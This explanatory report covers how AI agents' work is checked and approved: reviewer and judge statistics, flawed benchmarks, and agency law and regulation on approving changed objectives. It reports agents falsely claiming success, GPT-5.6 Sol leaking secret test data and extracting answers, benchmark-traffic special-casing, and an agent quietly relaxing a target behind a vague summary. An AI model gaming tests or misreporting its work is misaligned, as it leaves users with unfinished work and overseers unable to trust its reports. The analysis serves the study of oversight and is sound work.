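*Argus* reports running its system on 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to change real software and pass tests it hasn't seen. On 265 tasks, the Engineer, the role that writes the code, approved its own work. An independent Reviewer judged the other 466. The Reviewer accepted 388 at the first review, sent 43 back for another round and declared 35 blocked.

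Of the 43 tasks that the Reviewer sent back, 34 later passed the official tests. This suggests that its objections were often useful, but *Argus* doesn't report how many would have passed without the extra round. The Reviewer eventually accepted 22 of the 34 but never approved the other 12, so it may also have been too strict with some good work.

The system didn't assign tasks to the Reviewer at random, so comparing reviewed tasks with self-reviewed ones wouldn't show what the Reviewer adds. Reviewed tasks used 2.75 times as many input tokens and 1.8 times as much working time on average, so they were probably harder. The developers acknowledge that measuring how often the Reviewer accepts bad work would require random assignment and an outside check.

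Their figures still imply a minimum for the failed work that got through, although *Argus* doesn't calculate it. The system passed about 78% of the 731 tasks, so it failed about 161. Nine of those were tasks that the Reviewer had sent back. Even if all 35 blocked tasks failed too, that leaves:

161 − 35 − 9 = 117

These 117 failures must be among the 653 tasks that the Reviewer accepted at first review or the Engineer itself approved, so at least 18% of those tasks failed the official tests.

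The calculation assumes that the 78% covers all 731 tasks and that every self-reviewed task ended in approval. The counts in the paper's appendix match those in its main text. Because 78% is rounded, the minimum could be between about 113 and 120. The true number could be as high as 152 if all the blocked tasks in fact passed.

It is impossible to say how many of the 117 wrongly approved tasks the Reviewer accepted and how many the Engineer approved itself. If the Engineer approved all 117, it wrongly approved 44% of its own tasks, and the Reviewer wrongly accepted none at first review. If the Reviewer accepted all 117, they made up 30% of its first-round acceptances.

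### Judges that read the record

Mistaken acceptances are easiest to study where software can check the true result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents had to change flights, arrange refunds or fix devices. A program compared the state each agent left with the state the task required. Agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent's closing message claimed success.

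Advani then asked five models to judge a sample of these runs, using five prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64. The same model scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full specification of each task, which the agents hadn't seen, so a lack of information about the objective wasn't the main problem.

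The agents' wording influenced the judges too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. They are therefore more likely to reject work from an agent that admits failure than from a confident one that has failed just as badly. Hiding the agent's closing message takes almost no effort and modestly raised the best judge's own score, from 0.58 to 0.64.

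A simple program that Advani trained on the wording of closing messages had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.64 for the best judge. The study's main comparison exaggerates this gap. It assumes that a person can check only the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, and finds that the program's selection contains 72% of the false successes and the judge's contains 13%. Of the runs they flagged, 50% of the program's and 58% of the judge's were false successes, which is possible only if false successes made up about 7% of the program's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, checking a tenth of the runs can catch at most about a fifth of them. AUROC is the fairer measure because it doesn't depend on this mix.

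The program couldn't replace a reviewer. Half its warnings were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or vice versa. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the program and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

The judges in this single-author study were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. They also couldn't check the database, which would have shown whether the refund existed. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in shop tasks. Advani treats the benefit of independent checking as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check and it may differ in other ways.

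Claude Code's goal evaluator is in a similar position to these judges because it reads only the conversation. A user who wants better evidence can set up a Stop hook to run a script, such as the approved checkout benchmark, whenever the agent finishes a turn.

It also matters whether a judge looks at the steps or only at the result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared judges on runs with known faults, such as using the wrong tool or passing a tool a value that the agent had made up. A judge that looked only at the result flagged 34% of the runs with each of these two faults and 33% of the runs with no fault, so its warnings barely distinguished faulty runs of either kind from sound ones.

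A judge using a 14-billion-parameter model examined every step and caught all the runs with these two faults, with no false alarms. But an 8-billion-parameter model doing the same job flagged every clean run. The larger model's result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 4%. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, more than two in five of its warnings would be wrong. A set of fixed rules missed every wrong tool but caught every made-up value without a false alarm, so using a model may only add cost when a rule can define the fault.

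*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes LLM judges make when they assess agents that operate phones. Judges wrongly accept work when the final screen resembles the right one, when the agent has completed only part of the task, or when they overlook a condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date. They wrongly reject finished work when the evidence appeared on an earlier screen or when the change isn't visible, such as an item deleted from a database. A judge that saw only the checkout's benchmark result could similarly miss a deleted stock check.

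### Models judging their own work

Advani's data also include thousands of cases in which agents judged their own work. Among failed customer-service tasks, the share that the agent reported as successful ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

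In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, agents record "success" or "fail" themselves. They recorded "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two types of agent that always record success, so this isn't a general rate. The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, and lowest on the hardest, at 70%. Agents fail easy tasks less often, but seem less likely to notice when they do. Systems like Argus that let agents approve their own low-risk work should therefore check a random sample of it.

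An agent can overrate its own work without favouring it over another agent's. It may claim success simply because it never checked the database, in which case it would probably have believed the same claim from another agent. To test whether a model prefers its own work, researchers would need to have it judge both its own output and equally good output from another model, then compare the verdicts. Advani's figures don't come from such a comparison. They are a good reason not to let an agent's own verdict close a task, but a weaker reason to insist on a reviewer from another company.

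### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

Confident language doesn't affect the result of a written test, but the test may check the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Many of its tests were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI picked these tasks because models struggled with them, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, though the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

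In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that were not in the request. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise a way of labelling data in code. Its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the request, so a working solution failed if it used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the programmer who originally fixed it had fixed two others at the same time, and the tests covered all three.

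A model can also pass a flawed test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the software's later history.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

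The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review. It is a worrying fault for a model reviewer to overlook because it causes false completions. It is also hard to notice from scores alone, because the agents pass.

Argus worked on a set of the same size, 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so the audit affects how to interpret its 117 failures. Some were probably finished work that an overly strict test rejected, and some of the roughly 536 accepted tasks that passed may have been incomplete. The number of false completions could therefore be higher or lower than 117, and someone would have to examine the code to find out.

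If a test checks too little, a runtime that closes tasks automatically will close the task early, and the record will still look sound. A test that is too strict keeps finished work open, which wastes money and may push the agent to cheat, as GPT-5 often did when no honest solution could pass. OpenAI's first audit also shows that expert review before the work starts won't catch every fault.

### Code that passes but nobody would merge

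Even a sound test covers only part of what users want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pieces of code written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, judged whether they would merge each one. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written it.

METR found that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests. That figure accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments. METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

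Their reasons ranged from untidy code to changes that damaged other parts of the software or didn't fix the problem. Whether untidy code counts as a false completion depends on the contract. If the shop asked only for a faster checkout, untidy code that runs in 118 ms meets the objective. If the shop's engineers have to maintain the code for years, the contract should also require that it be maintainable, which a speed test can't check.

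METR found little sign that the tests rejected good work. In a small check of code that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, maintainers would have merged a solution to only one task. Some of the gap between this result and OpenAI's 59.4% arises because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed and asked whether working solutions could pass, while maintainers also demand good code.

The study probably overstates how much agents' code falls short today. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't revise their work after a rejection, whereas a human programmer normally would. But it is good evidence that passing tests is different from being accepted by a reviewer, because tests and reviewers judged the same code.

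*Argus* includes a case where an expert found a problem that tests had missed. Argus wrote a faster version of a calculation used in language models and submitted it to an open-source project, reporting that it passed 13 correctness checks and 14 repository tests. A maintainer who read the generated code noticed that it could become numerically unstable on long inputs. The project merged the code only after Argus fixed the problem.

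### Whether cheating counts

Two people can judge the same runs very differently if they disagree about what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model submitted trial solutions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

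METR's estimate depended mainly on how it treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same work. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't depend on the model alone. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

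A task contract also needs a rule against treating test traffic differently from real traffic. Suppose the agent makes the checkout recognise the benchmark's simulated customers and skip some work for them. The benchmark then shows 115 ms, but real customers still wait 135 ms. If the contract mentions only the benchmark result, the task would be closed as satisfied. The rule would keep it open, provided that something other than the benchmark checks for violations.

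A test can lose value even when nobody cheats. In another of Argus's projects, the system generated designs for porous crystals, and an outside program checked whether each was chemically plausible. Argus built its own scoring method to match that program's criteria. The pass rate was 43.4% when Argus generated one design per crystal, and rose to 61.4% when it generated 32 and kept the one with the best score. The developers point out that they designed the score on the same crystals and selected for what the program checks, so the higher rate doesn't establish that the designs would work. The usual remedy is to keep a separate test for closure. The checkout agent could tune its code on one sample of the shop's traffic, and the runtime could measure the result on another sample that the agent has never used.

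### Research and other work without a test

For some work, nobody can write a test that settles whether it is finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

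They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex had similar problems.

The researchers told the agents to send drafts to a second agent and to outside AI reviewing tools. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions, then finished with hours left and less than half of their budget for model use spent.

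These rejections count against the idea that AI reviewers always approve AI work, but they don't prove that the reviewers judged it well, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two bad papers. The agents could finish without the reviewers' approval, so even accurate reviews couldn't have prevented a false completion. If a runtime had required an acceptance, the projects would probably have ended as out of budget, which would at least have been accurate.

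Expert judgment also has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for this to matter, but a verdict on a borderline paper would be harder to trust. They also describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A single expert's acceptance is therefore limited evidence that research is finished, unless the expert knows the question unusually well and has time to examine the work.

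### Matching the check to the task

A test is enough when a program can observe everything the user asked for and the agent can't change the test or read the answers. Updating records in a database, converting files and reducing a measured delay can meet these conditions. Somebody should still compare the test with the request before work begins, and mistakes should be easy to undo, because even carefully reviewed benchmarks have contained many faulty tests.

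A model reviewer suits work with many explicit requirements that take some reading to check. It can confirm that each quotation in a brief supports its claim, that a manual covers every feature, or that a change to the code hasn't removed a safeguard. It needs to open the files or query the system itself, because judges that had only the transcript did little better than guessing in Advani's tests. Before relying on one, a company should try it on work it knows to be good and work it knows to be bad, including some with a confident but false closing message. Where an undetected mistake would be serious, the reviewer's acceptance shouldn't be enough to close the task.

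Experts are necessary when the standard calls for judgment, as it does for original research, product design or code that others will maintain. It makes sense to have them review the work only after tests and a model reviewer have found the obvious faults. For a close or high-stakes decision, two experts who judge separately are better than one, because a disagreement shows that the contract doesn't settle the question.

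Many tasks need more than one of these checks. The runtime can measure that the checkout takes 118 ms, a model reviewer can confirm that the stock check still runs, and one of the shop's engineers can decide whether the code is fit to maintain. The closing record should list what each of them checked. When Argus designed a computer chip, its Reviewer certified that the design worked in simulation and met its speed and size targets. It also listed what nobody had tested, including power use and the physical chip. If no engineer has looked at the checkout's code, the record should list maintainability as unchecked, so that "satisfied" doesn't appear to cover it.

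## Who answers for a wrong amendment or closure

A closing record that lists who checked what also shows whom to ask when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the checkout task closed as satisfied without the stock check, and the shop sells 300 items it doesn't have over one weekend. The customers will want refunds from the shop, whoever or whatever approved the change. The shop will want to know whether anyone else should share the cost.

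One answer is to give the power to decide to whoever bears the loss, because a decider who pays for mistakes has a reason to look closely. A careful check pays for itself, from the decider's point of view, if:

share of the loss the decider bears × reduction in the chance of a mistake × size of the loss > cost of the check

Suppose overselling would cost $20,000 and a $500 check cuts the chance of it from 10% to 2%. The check saves $1,600 on average, so a shop that bears the whole loss should pay for the check. A reviewer that bears a tenth of the loss saves only $160, so on money alone it would skip the check. A model or a fixed rule bears none of the loss, so only the people and companies behind it can respond to this incentive.

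The weakness of this answer is that a contract can shift liability to a party who isn't competent to judge the work. Liability is therefore a better reason to let a shop owner choose the reviewer and refuse amendments than to make the owner inspect the work.

### What an agent may do without asking

Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. It summarizes judge-made law and courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control.

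Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct call for, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The agent's reading of those objectives must be reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs.

Authority to sign a document doesn't extend to everything in it. In an Open Casebook example, a man hires an agent to buy first-edition books, and the seller turns out to have bullied him at school. The agent may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends the buyer's claims over the bullying to private arbitration. The example draws on a real case in which a tax and estate lawyer signed a hospital admission form containing an arbitration clause, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority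 to do so.

A programmer hired to bring the checkout below 120 ms could therefore rewrite a database query without asking. Relaxing the target to 140 ms isn't incidental to reaching 120 ms, and a programmer who knows the shop means 120 can't reasonably read the target as "about 120".

Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree.

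### Approving after the fact

In a long task, the user may learn of a change only after the agent has made it. Section 4.01 of the Restatement allows a principal to approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The act then counts as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to specific conduct, and that ambiguity weighs against ratification. In one example, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund. The other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court held that his actions didn't clearly ratify it.

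However, a principal can't always avoid liability by choosing not to investigate. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) concerned a company that owned student loans. Debt collectors hired by its loan servicer had allegedly used automatic diallers to call borrowers on numbers they hadn't agreed to be called on. The company's own audits had noted "improper collection practices", but it kept accepting the money the collectors brought in.

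Two of the three judges held that a jury could find ratification. Section 4.06 requires knowledge of the material facts, but the two judges said a principal can choose to approve without knowing them. A jury may infer that choice if the principal knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate but approved without investigating. The third judge thought the evidence was too weak, and the court sent the case back without finding the company liable. The same court's model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, seems stricter because it requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". It is therefore open to argument how much a principal can leave unknown and still be found to have ratified an act.

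DeMott notes that in the United States, a principal who ratifies an agent's act generally gives up any claims against the agent, unless the principal ratified to avoid a loss. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving those claims.

Legal systems also differ on how they treat silence. Under German law, the other party to a contract can demand to know whether the principal ratifies it, and no reply within two weeks counts as a refusal. Keeping the old task contract in force when a user doesn't answer applies the same default.

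### Approving a summary that hides the new target

Suppose the shop hired a freelance programmer, who changes the target from 120 ms to 140 ms and reports at the end of the job: "Performance criteria updated to reflect provider latency. All checks pass." The report doesn't include either number, and the owner presses "Approve".

The owner probably hasn't ratified the lower target, because the owner didn't know about it, and it was the most important fact about the change. The shop could still complain that the programmer hadn't done the job.

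If the screen had also said "1 success criterion relaxed", with a link to the details, the programmer would have a better argument, because the owner would have known of something a reasonable person would look into, as in *Henderson*. If the screen had shown "below 120 ms" beside "below 140 ms", the owner would almost certainly have ratified the change by pressing the button, and the shop might have lost its claim. The owner clicks the same button in all three cases, so the result depends largely on what the screen showed. It is less clear how a court would treat an owner worn down by sixty earlier requests.

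A principal can also approve an act without clicking a button. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a car dealer ratifies a salesman's defamation of a competitor on television by congratulating him on the appearance. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly keeping its benefit. A shop that discovers the lower target but wants to keep the faster code should therefore say in writing that it accepts the code but not the claim that the target was met.

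None of this affects what the shop owes to others. If it promised a partner 120 ms, approving 140 ms internally doesn't change that promise.

### Why the law treats an AI agent differently

These rules don't apply directly if the shop replaces the freelancer with an AI agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary. An AI agent owes the shop no legal duty and has no money to pay damages. Any claim the shop has is against the company that supplied or ran the agent, and depends largely on the shop's contract with that company. If the shop hires a firm that does the work with AI, the firm can be the shop's legal agent, and these rules then apply to the firm.

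Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to describe the problems that AI agents create, such as the discretion they have and the information they have that their users lack. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions, the law should hold the people and companies using them to objective standards of conduct.

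Agency law is therefore more useful for designing approvals than for recovering losses, since it provides no way to make a model pay for them. Its requirement that approval be specific and informed is a good standard for any screen where a user amends an objective.

A model or a rule can still have the power to decide, in the sense that the software acts on its decision. But it can't be answerable for that decision, so the person or company that gave it this power has to answer for doing so.

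### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

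These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Neither article mentions changing a task's objective or declaring a task finished, but both apply indirectly. An overseer who can disregard a system's output can reject a finished result, and one who can stop the system can cancel a task. The articles generally require that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

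An agent that speeds up an online checkout is probably not high-risk, but one that shortlists job applicants probably is. If the shortlisting agent quietly dropped one of the employer's criteria, a recruiter would have to be able to reject the shortlist, but neither article expressly requires the agent to ask first.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore has more detailed guidance on approvals. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for the agents' actions.

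IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests letting users add checkpoints. It does not list amending an objective or closing a task among these actions, though a user could add checkpoints for them. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For complicated cases, such as an agent's plan, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require written reasons for the decision.

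Approvers should have training and enough expertise to judge the work. IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If no approver is available, the software should refuse the action by default.

IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends recording whom the agent is acting for and what authority that person delegated, which generally shouldn't exceed the person's own. A record that leads only to a supervising agent would need a further link to someone who can be held responsible.

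One of its case studies shows how a person can remain answerable when a rule determines what an agent may do. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets the agent's limits by issuing a cryptographic credential that specifies which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and logs the attempt.

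The United States is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets no rules. It asks how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions, how to keep a tamper-proof log of the agent's actions and intent, and how to prevent someone from later denying that they gave an authorisation (non-repudiation). It doesn't address who should approve a change of objective.

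NIST's project on software and AI agent identity drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the work as still soliciting comments.

### A signature the software waits for

*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a stricter checkpoint for licensing nuclear reactors. AI agents for the reactor company and the regulator would exchange questions and documents directly. Agents could draft a binding act, but only a person could commit to it. The paper's reason is that statutes give regulatory authority to accountable officials. The protocol has been demonstrated only in a mock review, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not work this way today.

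The protocol works as follows:

1. Agents complete routine tasks, such as looking up a design parameter, without asking anyone.
2. A task that would create a legal commitment, such as submitting an application, has to pause before it can complete.
3. The agent sends an authorised person a summary of the proposed action.
4. The task completes only if that person adds a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved it. If the person refuses, the task ends as failed and the record includes the reason.

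In the mock review, the regulator's agent asked twice for evidence that the fault-detection software had been validated. The company's agent replied that the formal test reports weren't finished and that no independent reviewer had checked the preliminary results. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal demand for the missing documents. A human reviewer had to confirm the demand before it could be issued.

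The third step is the weak point because the agent writes the summary. An official could sign an accurate record of a decision without understanding it, much as the shop owner approved a target that wasn't in the message. Dave and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination". Their protocol requires agents to trace binding claims to sources, and authorised reviewers can read the whole record at any time. For an amended objective, the signature should cover the exact old and new wording as well as the summary.

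### What the record must hold

A useful record lets someone reconstruct a decision without relying on the agent's later account of it. For each amendment or closure, it should include:

- **The version approved.** This means the exact wording before and after the change, with the time. Dave and colleagues would also store a hash of each document, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
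- **Who proposed the change and who decided on it.** For a person, the record needs a name and the source of that person's authority. For a model, it needs the version and the person or company that gave it the power to decide.
- **The evidence the decider saw.** The record should keep the screen as it appeared and separate what it displayed from what was available behind a link.
- **The rule applied.** This includes the rule's version and who adopted it.
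- **What the software then did.** Some approval systems have carried out actions that the user rejected.

With this information, the shop could work out who is responsible for the missing stock check. If the owner knew that the change would allow overselling and approved it, the owner is responsible. If the screen showed only "remove one slow test", the shop should hold whoever supplied the agent and the approval screen responsible. If a rule let the agent remove any test that took over 30 seconds, whoever adopted the rule should answer for it. If the owner refused and the software deleted the test anyway, whoever built or ran the software is at fault. The shop may still have to refund its customers in every case, but it would know what to fix and whom to ask for compensation.

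The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping but is weak evidence, since IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

Good records can also be used against the people who keep them. In *Henderson*, the company's audits became evidence that it knew about the calls. Under the majority's reasoning, deliberately not looking is a poor defence, even though this risk might tempt a company to check less.

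### Whether the developer's own reviewer is independent

Developers increasingly supply a second model to judge their agent's work. Even with a fresh context, that model isn't independent of the developer, because the developer chooses it, writes many of its instructions and can change either.

In agency law, which governs similar arrangements among people, an agent who appoints a subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does (Restatement of Agency, section 3.15). An agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each side that it also acts for the other, and must deal fairly with both (section 8.06). By analogy, the developer's reviewer should be treated as acting for the developer, and the user should know that.

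A developer's conflict of interest can also favour strict verdicts. Customers leave if they discover that the work is bad, and a developer that charges by usage earns more when its reviewer sends work back. The developer's reviewer can therefore be accurate, but the user has no independent assurance that it is.

Outside reviewers can have conflicts too. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A review can also be too narrow, whoever carries it out. The annual audit in *Henderson* focused on borrowers' repayment options and wasn't designed to check compliance with the law on automatic calls.

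A shop can test a reviewer's independence by asking who can replace it, who sets its instructions, where its evidence comes from, and whether its supplier gains from a particular verdict. It should also ask what the supplier would pay for a wrong verdict. In the earlier example, the supplier would have to bear at least 31% of the loss for the $500 check to make financial sense to it. IMDA advises organisations to settle such obligations in their contracts and to reconsider using an agent if any gaps leave too much risk.

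If the developer controls the reviewer and accepts no liability for the reviewer's verdicts, the review is part of the developer's quality control. The closing record should describe it that way so that nobody mistakes it for an outside check.
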